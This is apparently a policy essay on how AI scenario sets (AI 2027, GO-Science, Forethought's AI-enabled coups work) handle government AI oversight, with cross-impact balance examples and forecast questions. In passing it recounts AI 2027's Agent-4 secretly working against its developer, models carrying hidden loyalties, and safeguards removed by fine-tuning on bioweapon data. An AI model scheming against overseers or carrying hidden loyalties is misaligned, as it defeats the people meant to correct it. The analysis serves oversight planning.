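
Outside evaluators get a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, one week before its public release in July. One evaluator retrains the model on published data about biological weapons and finds that it then gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing them. The release goes ahead. The model's safeguards hold while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, but the government believes that terrorists who stole it might be able to destroy civilization.

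In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee is the body that can change a decision. The White House creates it in October after a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, OpenBrain. The committee consists of company leaders and government employees, and its legal basis is an amendment to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

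| Body in AI 2027 | Who staffs it | Can its findings change a decision? | Can it decline? | Does its condition depend on domestic politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | Government employees | No instance described | No decline described | No link described |
| UK AISI | British officials | No, since it does not see the newest models | Yes, OpenBrain keeps it in the dark by May 2027 | No, it depends on the wording of an agreement |
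| Outside evaluators | Independent testers | Their warning does not stop the July release | No decline described | No, it depends on the company |
| Oversight Committee | Executives and officials, later including the President | Yes | Yes, members could purge one another | Yes, increasingly from 2028 |

GO-Science builds its scenarios from six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: AI's capability, how widely it is available, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. None of them covers whether a government can test a model, even though UK AISI helped produce the scenarios. GO-Science deliberately left out all British policy responses so that officials could add their own and see how those policies would fare.

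International cooperation comes closest to oversight, because its highest score means countries agree on standards for governing AI. In the "Augmented Growth" scenario, allies agree on safety standards but struggle to verify compliance. GO-Science also expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they improve. If so, a testing agency with a flat budget will fall behind in all five scenarios, though GO-Science does not state this.

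Davidson and colleagues want governments to increase their oversight of leading AI projects and developers to check models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group. But Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. An evaluator who works for the president could help catch a disloyal company executive, but she would be in a much weaker position if she found that a model was secretly loyal to the president.

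### Whether oversight depends on politics

For most of AI 2027, oversight weakens because AI research moves too fast for officials to follow and fear of Chinese spies keeps the project secret, not because of elections or courts. UK AISI loses access through a gap in its agreement with OpenBrain, which promised to share models before "deployment." OpenBrain counts only releases to outside customers as deployment, so it can use a model internally for months without sharing it.

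In this part of AI 2027, the closest event to a purge happens inside the company. In May 2027 the defense contract begins requiring security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathize with AI safety. It removes the last group because they might become whistleblowers. Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently considered how a government might remove people for their views, but they applied the idea to people who build the models, not those who test them for the state.

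AI 2027 treats weak checks on the president as a fixed condition. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain because they are "too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." This may be a fair forecast, but it means the story never compares a country whose legislature restrains the president with one whose legislature does not.

Politics becomes important only in 2028. By then the committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition's candidate, and it controls an AI that could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee gives both major parties equal access. Some members support this on principle, but the committee also fears whistleblowers and a backlash from Congress, the public and the courts if it picked the winner. These checks failed to restrain the company in 2027 but still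 work on the committee in 2028. Afterwards the committee must either give up its power or use it to end democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider both outcomes plausible.

The report *AI-Enabled Coups* links oversight to politics throughout. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists three routes to power that he and Davidson discuss, including "autocratisation," in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The report's main argument is that AI could free leaders from relying on human staff. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, even dictators today depend on other people, including soldiers and civil servants. If AI systems could do these people's jobs and were loyal to one leader, nobody would be left to refuse an order.

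This argument weakens one reason to think a regime change might spare skilled testers, which is that the ruler needs them. AI evaluators could give a ruler both skill and obedience. AI 2027 similarly compares loyal AIs with an executive who changes hiring rules to favor loyalists, except that the AIs would be more consistently loyal than any human. The argument applies only to AI that can replace human experts almost entirely, so it has little bearing on an institute in 2026.

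GO-Science does not connect politics with oversight in its six uncertainties. In its "Slow Burn" future, in which AI progress slows, populist parties campaign against AI, and hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters online. The populists mainly discourage companies from adopting AI, and the foreign campaigns reduce trust in elections, but neither affects anyone's ability to test a model.

The texts therefore differ in how they handle governance capacity:

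- GO-Science in effect holds British capacity fixed, because it leaves out anything the British government might do.
- AI 2027 holds the US institute fixed and lets the rest of oversight vary, at first independently of politics and then, from 2028, closely tied to it.
- *AI-Enabled Coups* ties capacity to politics from the start, since the people who supervise AI may also be the ones who misuse it.

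### Later scenarios

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since changed some of these assumptions. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind. This makes the government's independence more important, because a president who faces three leading companies can favor one of them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong named a competent US government as one of the scenario's main assumptions.

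The group's next work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI progress and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, another co-author of AI 2027, as wanting to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan requires each government to be able to tell whether the other is cheating. In the United States, that ability would have to survive at least three presidential elections before 2040, any of which could bring in a president who distrusts the agreement or the people who monitor it.

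Other authors treat governance as uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says geopolitical and governance uncertainties make history a less useful guide to advanced AI. This is a reasonable starting point, but a single rating for governance would hide which parts of a country's capacity are strong or weak.

### What had come true by late 2026

AI 2027 was roughly right about how little influence the government's testers would have, judging by the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026. Security agencies had a larger role than the government's testing institute, as in the scenario. Oversight also expanded after a frightening new model appeared, through agreements with companies instead of a new law.

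AI 2027 has so far been too pessimistic about British access to American models. In July 2026, UK AISI could still compare a Chinese model with the best American ones. But the loophole that OpenBrain exploits may well exist in reality. CAISI's agreements provide for tests before and after release, and a company could argue that they do not cover a model it never plans to release.

AI 2027 missed the decline of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). A company briefing the institute in February 2027, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, might deal with an acting head and with staff who also report to the White House. The reported removal of Collin Burns from CAISI over his past at Anthropic resembles the scenario's firings at OpenBrain, but it happened inside the government.

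The real government also intervened much sooner than the one in AI 2027. In the scenario, the President still protects OpenBrain from regulation in July 2027 and imposes the committee only in October. The Trump administration restricted a leading company's models 16 months before that. AI 2027 also leaves the congressional elections out of its account of late 2026, although the Democrats' victory will let them issue subpoenas from January 2027. In the scenario, Congress issues subpoenas only after the leak.

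GO-Science published its scenarios on June 15, 2026, three days after the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Two of the scenarios cover part of this. In "Transformation Economy," Britain becomes more dependent on the United States, and in "Slow Burn," governments increasingly use trade controls to limit access to what AI development needs. But the scenarios' measure of availability concerns the public's access to AI systems. If British firms can buy American models, that measure would be the same whether or not UK AISI can examine the models before release.

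Nobody has attempted the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Dismissals, executive orders and a Supreme Court ruling weakened checks on the US president in 2025 and 2026, but none of these required AI. These events are evidence that a government can remove checks on itself, but not yet that AI makes it easier to do so.

### When the omissions are defensible

Authors can defend leaving oversight out because each added variable makes a set of scenarios harder to manage. For its first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, GO-Science used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It narrowed these to 13, and experts then voted for the final five. Six uncertainties give 64 combinations, and a seventh would give 128.

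This defense works well for many uses of the scenarios. An official planning retraining for displaced accountants does not need to know how many people work at UK AISI. The defense fails for any policy that relies on someone noticing a dangerous model in time, such as a plan to restrict a model's release once tests show it can help make a biological weapon. GO-Science's reason for excluding British policy is sound, but it does not cover changes in American oversight, which Britain cannot control and may need to plan for.

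Short timelines are a different defense. In AI 2027, only eight months pass between the briefing of AISI and the creation of the committee. Nobody could rebuild a depleted testing team in that time, so AI 2027 could reasonably ignore recovery. But decline is much faster than recovery. In June 2026, officials reportedly stopped most of CAISI's public assessments with a single instruction. The institute's condition at the start of the story also matters more when there is no time to improve it. IFP, a Washington think tank concerned about the same automation of AI research, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its regular budget. An institute with that much funding might have had more to contribute in February 2027.

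The authors' timelines have also grown longer. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could replace the best human programmers. A longer scenario has to cover more budgets, resignations and elections, and *Plan A* covers more than a decade of them.

The authors could argue that a few leaders will make the important decisions whatever the testers report. The events of June 2026 give this some support. But the slowdown ending of AI 2027 is itself a good argument for technical expertise. The committee's 6–4 vote does not shut down Agent-4. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, raising the number of people in the project with relevant experience from about ten to about fifty. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and gather enough evidence to persuade the company to shut the model down.

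In AI 2027, six members of the oversight body vote to slow down. If two of them had voted the other way, Agent-4 would have stayed in full use and the outsiders might never have arrived. Before voting, the members heard from researchers and executives who all worked for the company they were supposed to oversee. A skilled public institute could have given them an independent opinion, but the scenario gives its five AISI staff no role.

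## Building the link into a set of scenarios

A scenario author who includes an AI oversight body has to decide how closely to tie it to politics. Weaker checks on a government make damage to the body more likely but not certain, so a good set of scenarios should link the two variables without merging them into one.

### Why two independent axes mislead

Scenario planners often pick two uncertainties, draw them as crossing axes and write a story for each of the four quadrants. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) notes that researchers have called this the standard approach, although practitioners interpret it in very different ways. An example from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, crosses social cohesion with the speed of technology adoption and fills all four quadrants. Mutomorro, a consultancy, advises planners to choose independent axes. Executive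 power and AI oversight are not independent of each other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author thinks there is a 40 percent chance of executive dominance, meaning that courts, Congress and the press can no longer reliably stop or expose what the president does. She puts the chance that the oversight body ends up hollowed out at 60 percent if dominance occurs and 20 percent if it doesn't. The chance of both dominance and hollowing-out is 60 percent of 40 percent, or 24 percent. The chance of hollowing-out without dominance is 20 percent of 60 percent, or 12 percent, so the overall chance of hollowing-out is 36 percent.

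If she instead treats the two as independent, she will multiply the overall rates, 40 percent by 36 percent, and get 14.4 percent.

| Combination | With the link | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance, body hollowed out | 24% | 14.4% |
| Dominance, body intact | 16% | 25.6% |
| Checks hold, body hollowed out | 12% | 21.6% |
| Checks hold, body intact | 48% | 38.4% |

Treating the failures as independent lowers the estimated chance of the worst combination by two-fifths. That error matters because Congress, the courts and the press might make up for a weak institute. If they fail in the same scenarios as the institute, a plan that relies on them as a backup is less safe than it looks.

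If the author states only that dominance has a 40 percent chance and hollowing-out 36 percent, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 36 percent. Her numbers can also contradict one another. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out requirements that overall and conditional probabilities must meet together. For example, if dominance has a 40 percent chance and hollowing-out has a 60 percent chance given dominance, the chance of both is 24 percent, so the overall chance of hollowing-out cannot be 20 percent.

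### How climate scenarios project governance

Climate researchers have already tried to connect governance to the rest of a scenario. They use five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), stories about how population, income, education and institutions may develop this century. In SSP1, the "green road," institutions become more effective and countries cooperate. In SSP3, the "rocky road," countries are rivals and governance is rather ineffective. At first, the SSPs described governance only in words.

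Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2020), in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, supplied them. They took the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and corruption, and averaged the six into a score from 0 to 1. Using data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015, they estimated this equation:

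governance = β₁ × ln(GDP per person) + β₂ × (share of people with higher education) + β₃ × (gap between men's and women's years of schooling) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as culture, and the year effect absorbs shocks that hit all of them. The SSPs already had projections for income, education and the schooling gap, so the researchers could use these in the equation to calculate a governance score for each country up to 2100. They also had to assume how fast the lasting differences between countries would shrink. In SSP1 the differences disappear by 2130, and in SSP3 they never disappear.

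About 30 percent of the world's population would still live in weakly governed countries in 2050 under SSP3, while weak governance would almost have disappeared under SSP1. Depending on the pathway, governance scores in Nigeria or Somalia would either stagnate or end up to three times as high.

AI scenario writers could copy the idea of changing governance along with the rest of the story. This keeps people who use these projections from accidentally combining SSP3's poor schooling with SSP1's excellent institutions.

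The equation itself would be much less useful to them. Its projected scores for rich countries such as Germany and Japan stay high in every pathway, so it would give little warning of decline in the countries that have AI safety institutes. In 2025 the United States was still rich and well educated, yet it lost almost a quarter of its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. An equation based on income and schooling could hardly have predicted that drop, although the index measures something narrower than the six indicators.

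The projections are also optimistic by construction. Even in SSP3, no country's social and economic development goes backward, although Syria's collapse shows that this can happen. Andrijevic (2023) later wrote that the pathways were never meant to capture rapid political deterioration. She also stresses that the study measured how governance, income and education move together and did not try to establish causes. These correlations are enough to keep a scenario consistent, but a government couldn't use them to work out which reform would protect an agency.

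Other climate researchers want the pathways to include more politics. *Climate Futures are Political Futures* argues that models underestimate climate risk because they omit political development. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* finds that the narratives cover too little about participation, accountability and justice. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, has projected the rule of law using one of V-Dem's indices, while *Integrating Political Futures in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Gilmore, Rudolfsen and Buhaug, 2026) proposes asking experts. For AI oversight, expert judgment is the only practical choice at present, because the institutes are about three years old and there aren't 20 years of data to fit.

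### Turning judgments into consistent scenarios

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) is a method for turning judgments of this kind into scenarios. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published it in 2006. The analyst chooses a few factors, lists the possible states of each, and scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, consultations with experts or experienced estimation.

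A scenario consists of one state for each factor. To test it, the author takes one factor at a time and adds up the scores that the other chosen states give to each of its possible states. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has the highest total or ties for it. In symbols, let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j. A scenario z is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l of that factor,

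Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations. Only two are consistent, one in which everybody is indifferent and one in which two people agree and three disagree.

### A worked case with three factors

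The following case has three factors, and its scores are illustrative:

- Executive power: checks hold (R1) or the executive dominates (R2).
- AI oversight: an independent body (O1), security testing run by the executive (O2) or a hollowed-out body (O3).
- Events: a quiet period (P1) or a major AI incident (P2).

Each row of the table below shows how one state affects the states of the other factors.

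| | O1 | O2 | O3 | R1 | R2 | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, checks hold | 2 | 0 | −2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| R2, executive dominance | −3 | 1 | 2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| O1, independent body | | | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| O2, executive-run testing | | | | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| O3, hollowed out | | | | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| P1, quiet | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| P2, major incident | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | | |

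The scores reflect a few simple beliefs. Working checks protect an independent body, while a dominant executive opposes one. Quiet periods encourage neglect under any government. After an incident, officials want testers again, preferably ones they control, and the president has a reason to take more power. Working oversight makes incidents less likely, whether it is independent or controlled by officials, and a hollowed-out body makes them more likely. Each state's scores across the possible states of another factor add up to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends, because a push toward one state is also a push away from the others.

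The combination of checks that hold (R1), independent oversight (O1) and quiet events (P1) is consistent, because each state has the highest total for its factor. For oversight, adding the R1 row (2, 0, −2) to the P1 row (−1, −1, 2) gives 1 for O1, −1 for O2 and 0 for O3. For executive power, the O1 and P1 rows add up to 1 for R1 and −1 for R2. For events, the R1 and O1 rows add up to 1 for P1 and −1 for P2.

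The next table repeats these sums for all 12 combinations. The last column shows which states would have to change.

| Combination | R1, R2 | O1, O2, O3 | P1, P2 | Pressure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-O1-P1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1 | None |
| R1-O1-P2 | 0, 0 | 3, 2, −5 | 1, −1 | To P1 |
| R1-O2-P1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1 | To R2 and O1 |
| R1-O2-P2 | −2, 2 | 3, 2, −5 | 1, −1 | To R2, O1 and P1 |
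| R1-O3-P1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | −2, 2 | To O1 and P2 |
| R1-O3-P2 | −1, 1 | 3, 2, −5 | −2, 2 | To R2 and O1 |
| R2-O1-P1 | 1, −1 | −4, 0, 4 | 1, −1 | To R1 and O3 |
| R2-O1-P2 | 0, 0 | −2, 3, −1 | 1, −1 | To O2 and P1 |
| R2-O2-P1 | −1, 1 | −4, 0, 4 | 1, −1 | To O3 |
| R2-O2-P2 | −2, 2 | −2, 3, −1 | 1, −1 | To P1 |
| R2-O3-P1 | 0, 0 | −4, 0, 4 | −2, 2 | To P2 |
| R2-O3-P2 | −1, 1 | −2, 3, −1 | −2, 2 | To O2 |

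Only R1-O1-P1 is consistent. To see what happens elsewhere, the author can move each factor to the state with the highest total and repeat the sums, keeping the current state if there is a tie. Under executive dominance this produces a loop:

1. In a quiet period, the government lets its executive-run testing decay (R2-O2-P1 to R2-O3-P1).
2. The hollowed-out body misses a danger, and a major incident follows (to R2-O3-P2).
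3. The incident makes the government rebuild security testing under its own control (to R2-O2-P2).
4. Testing works, events become quiet, and neglect sets in again (to R2-O2-P1).

Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for deciding which factors change at each step. All four produce the same loop, because only one factor is under pressure to change at each step.

The choice of rule matters more for R1-O3-P2, a democracy that has neglected its testers and then suffers an incident. If every factor under pressure moves at once, the country ends up in the loop. If only the factor under the most pressure moves, the government restores independent oversight first and the country returns to R1-O1-P1. The author can build a good story around whether the country repairs its oversight before the president uses the emergency to gain power.

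The result also depends on whether executive-run testing prevents incidents. If it does not, perhaps because officials ignore the findings, its effect on events is (0, 0) instead of (1, −1), and the totals for P1 and P2 in R2-O2-P2 are both 0. A tie is enough for consistency, so executive dominance with security testing and continuing incidents becomes a second consistent scenario. The loop disappears because incidents no longer stop and the government never relaxes. Weimer-Jehle calls such a scenario "marginal" because any further push toward quiet would make it inconsistent.

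### What the sums cannot prove

The exercise shows what follows from a set of beliefs but provides no evidence that the beliefs are true. Someone who thinks neglect is rare would change the P1 row and might get a different answer. The totals are also crude because they treat three weak influences as equal to one strong one.

A small change can overturn the result. If R1's effect on oversight were (1, 0, −1) instead of (2, 0, −2), working checks would protect the independent body a little less. In quiet times the hollowed-out state would then have the highest score, 1 to 0, and none of the 12 combinations would be consistent. An author who gets only one consistent scenario should test it this way before giving it much weight.

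A consistent scenario is also not necessarily a likely one. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, object to using CIB to judge the safety of facilities such as nuclear waste stores. In an example from Weimer-Jehle's 2006 paper, only 3 of 324 combinations are consistent, and someone who studies only those three may miss most of the danger. The 2022 paper also constructs a small set of scores for which no combination is consistent, so the method can leave an author with no scenarios.

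The worked case shows how serious this objection is, because its only consistent scenario is one where checks hold, oversight is independent and nothing bad happens. A planner who wrote up only that scenario would prepare for the future that needs the least preparation. Salo and colleagues concede that scenario writers can avoid this by deliberately adding risky scenarios, which here are the stages of the loop and the democracy that neglects its testers.

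Their own solution is to convert the experts' judgments into limits on the probability of every combination, and then calculate the lowest and highest risk consistent with those limits. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo also develop a probabilistic method for exploring possible futures. These approaches require more from the experts but provide some information about likelihood. An author could reasonably use CIB to find out how the factors might influence one another, and a table of joint probabilities to decide how much attention each combination deserves.

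### Adding dates

The loop doesn't specify how long each step takes, but in AI the timing matters a great deal. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time of this length at about four months, including 4.2 months from UK AISI in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and roughly four from Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

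If a depleted testing team needs four years to rebuild, as in the invented staffing example, AI task length would double about 12 times in that period. It would grow 4,096-fold, from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about two working years. This is an extrapolation, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the doubling time returned to the seven months typical of 2019 to 2025, task length would double about seven times and still grow more than a hundredfold. In either case, almost none of the team's original tests would still be useful by the time it had rebuilt.

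A scenario author should therefore set a separate speed for each change. A president can stop an institute's publications in a day and replace its director within a week. The institute might lose a third of its staff over a year or two, and replacing the lost experience takes longer. Budgets change once a year at most, and a new statute may take several Congresses to pass.

These speeds change the worked case, because step 3 of the loop assumes that a frightened government can revive testing. The Trump administration could do this in spring 2026 because CAISI had kept a capable core of staff. If those people had already left, officials could have ordered new tests immediately but might have waited years for anyone to do them well. In a realistic story, R2-O3-P2 (a hollowed-out body during a run of incidents) could therefore last much longer than the quiet period before it.

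*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) adapts CIB to cover several periods in turn. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) runs it from 2025 to 2050 and adds shocks to see whether the consistent scenarios survive. For a story that covers only two or three years, writing down a minimum time for each change is probably enough.

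### Indicators for each part of capacity

A label such as "hollowed out" is useful only if readers can tell whether it applies. The indicators below cover the four parts of governance capacity, and the last column shows where CAISSI, the American institute, stood in late 2026.

| Part of capacity | Indicator | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and resources | Share of posts filled, including the director's | No permanent director since July |
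| Skill and resources | Specialists who run tests, and how many have over two years' experience | Number unpublished, some departures |
| Skill and resources | Money spent each year, without loans | About $10 million |
| Skill and resources | Models tested before release | Over 40 evaluations in total by May, number before release unpublished |
| Independence | Reporting line, and who must approve a finding | Formally NIST, informally also a White House office |
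| Authority to act | Statute that lets the body demand access or makes its findings binding | None |
| Public disclosure | Reports on named models, as a share of models tested | Most assessments halted |

An author should record the direction of each indicator separately, because an average would have hidden the institute's mixed record in 2026.

Some indicators need careful definition. Spending is a better measure of funding than appropriations, because a president may withhold money that Congress has provided. Whether a statute counts as authority to act depends on what it says. The pending House bill would not count, because it gives the institute no power over developers.

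The reporting line includes people who can influence the institute but don't appear on its organization chart. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* lists Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, among the leaders of Trump's new AI group. He is in charge of federal personnel rules, and the group deals with AI companies on the president's behalf. This does not show that anyone has used those rules against testers, but an author who tracks independence should watch for it.

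Tests by private auditors should be counted separately from government tests. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. RedState, a conservative outlet that welcomes the accord, notes that it names no standards for the audits. The audits could improve safety, but they would not show that the government can still test a model itself.

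### Two forecast questions

Forecast questions can test a scenario's assumptions if they have exact rules. The American institute has already had three names, so another renaming could decide the answer to a question about whether "CAISSI" will publish something. The questions below therefore define the body by what it does.

**Question 1. Will the US government publish test results for at least three new American AI models in 2027?**

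- Publisher: Any office of the federal executive branch counts, whatever its name or department. A joint test counts if federal employees ran part of it. An audit that a company commissioned does not count.
- Models: The model must be a general-purpose system that produces text or code. Its developer must have its headquarters in the United States and must have first offered the model to customers on or after July 1, 2026. It does not matter whether the report calls it "AI," "SI" or something else.
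- Results: The report must name the model and give at least one numerical result from a test of its cyber, biological or chemical capabilities, or of its safeguards against misuse in those areas. Several reports on one model count once.
- Publication: The report must first appear on a public government website between January 1 and December 31, 2027, and stay there for at least 30 days. Archived copies are acceptable proof.
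- Answer: Yes if at least three models qualify. Otherwise no, even if the government tested more models in secret or closed its testing office.

**Question 2. Will the US government spend at least $20 million on civilian AI testing in fiscal year 2028?**

- Offices: Count every federal office outside the military and the intelligence agencies that tests private developers' models for cyber, biological or chemical capabilities. In December 2026 this includes CAISSI. If the government renames, moves, merges or splits an office, follow the testing work and add the amounts together.
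- Money: Count what the government legally committed between October 1, 2027, and September 30, 2028, excluding loans. If an office has other duties, count only the money assigned to testing, unless testing is its main duty.
- Sources: Use a federal budget document, a GAO report or an inspector general's report published by June 30, 2029. If none gives the amount, use the sum in the appropriations law or Congress's accompanying statement, minus anything GAO finds that the administration withheld.
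- Answer: Yes if the total is at least $20 million. If no public source gives an amount, the answer is no, so that secrecy cannot cancel the question.

The $20 million threshold is twice the institute's regular budget and equals the sum in the House bill. A question about the number of testers would measure skill more directly, but the government does not publish that number. If the testing moved to the National Security Agency, the answer to the second question might be no even though the government still had skilled testers. Oversight would then count as executive-run (O2) rather than hollowed out (O3).

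The same questions can measure the link to politics if forecasters answer each one twice. They would first assume that V-Dem's 2028 report puts US legislative constraints on the executive in 2027 at or below their 2025 level of 0.61, and then assume a higher score. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of three published reports in the first case and 50 percent in the second believes in a strong link, while one who gives equal answers believes in none. Only one of the assumptions will come true, so nobody can check the other answer, but similar questions about several countries would give some evidence on both.

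### False precision, bias and complexity

Nobody knows whether the chance of executive dominance is 40 percent, and a single figure can make a guess look scientific, so an author can give ranges instead. If dominance is 30 to 50 percent likely, and hollowing-out is 50 to 70 percent likely when it occurs, the chance of both is 15 to 35 percent. She should publish the whole range, even though it is wide. Multiplying the overall rates gives too low a figure for the two together whenever hollowing-out is more likely under dominance than without it, so the direction of the error is much more certain than its size. Leaving out the numbers would not avoid the guesswork, because an author who treats the axes as independent has already assumed that the link is zero.

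Political bias is harder to remove. Critics of a president may be too quick to see dominance and to assume that it does harm. The scores in the worked case assume that a dominant executive tends to hollow out its testers, and a supporter of presidential control could fairly disagree. She might change R2's effect on oversight from (−3, 1, 2) to (−2, 3, −1), because a president who can overrule rival agencies may build a better testing program. In a quiet period under dominance, the totals for O1, O2 and O3 would then be −3, 2 and 1. R2-O2-P1 would become consistent, meaning that a dominant executive could run competent testing for years.

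The critic and the supporter would still agree on the other six rows, and on R1-O1-P1 as a stable outcome. They would disagree about whether a president who faces few checks keeps funding good testers when no recent incident has frightened him. The indicators can provide evidence on this, especially spending and experienced staff after a year without incidents. Authors should publish both sets of scores and show where the results differ. They can also ask each scorer to repeat the exercise with a president of the other party, and discuss any score that changes.

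The last objection is that scenario sets already have too many variables. Salo and colleagues calculate that ten factors with five states each give about 9.7 million combinations, while most policy exercises based on expert opinion develop between four and eight scenarios. Adding factors also makes the scoring more laborious. The worked case needs 32 scores, and a fourth factor with three states would raise that to 74.

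But an author can include oversight without adding scenarios or using CIB. If she already has four scenarios, she can decide how strong the checks on the executive are in each, choose a state of oversight that is likely given those checks, and briefly describe the four parts of capacity. In a scenario with a dominant president, for example, the government might have 20 testers, half of them hired in the past year, who report to the White House and publish nothing. The president could still stop a release with a letter. At least one other scenario should break the usual pattern, for example by showing a healthy democracy that has let its testers leave, so that readers don't assume the pattern always holds.
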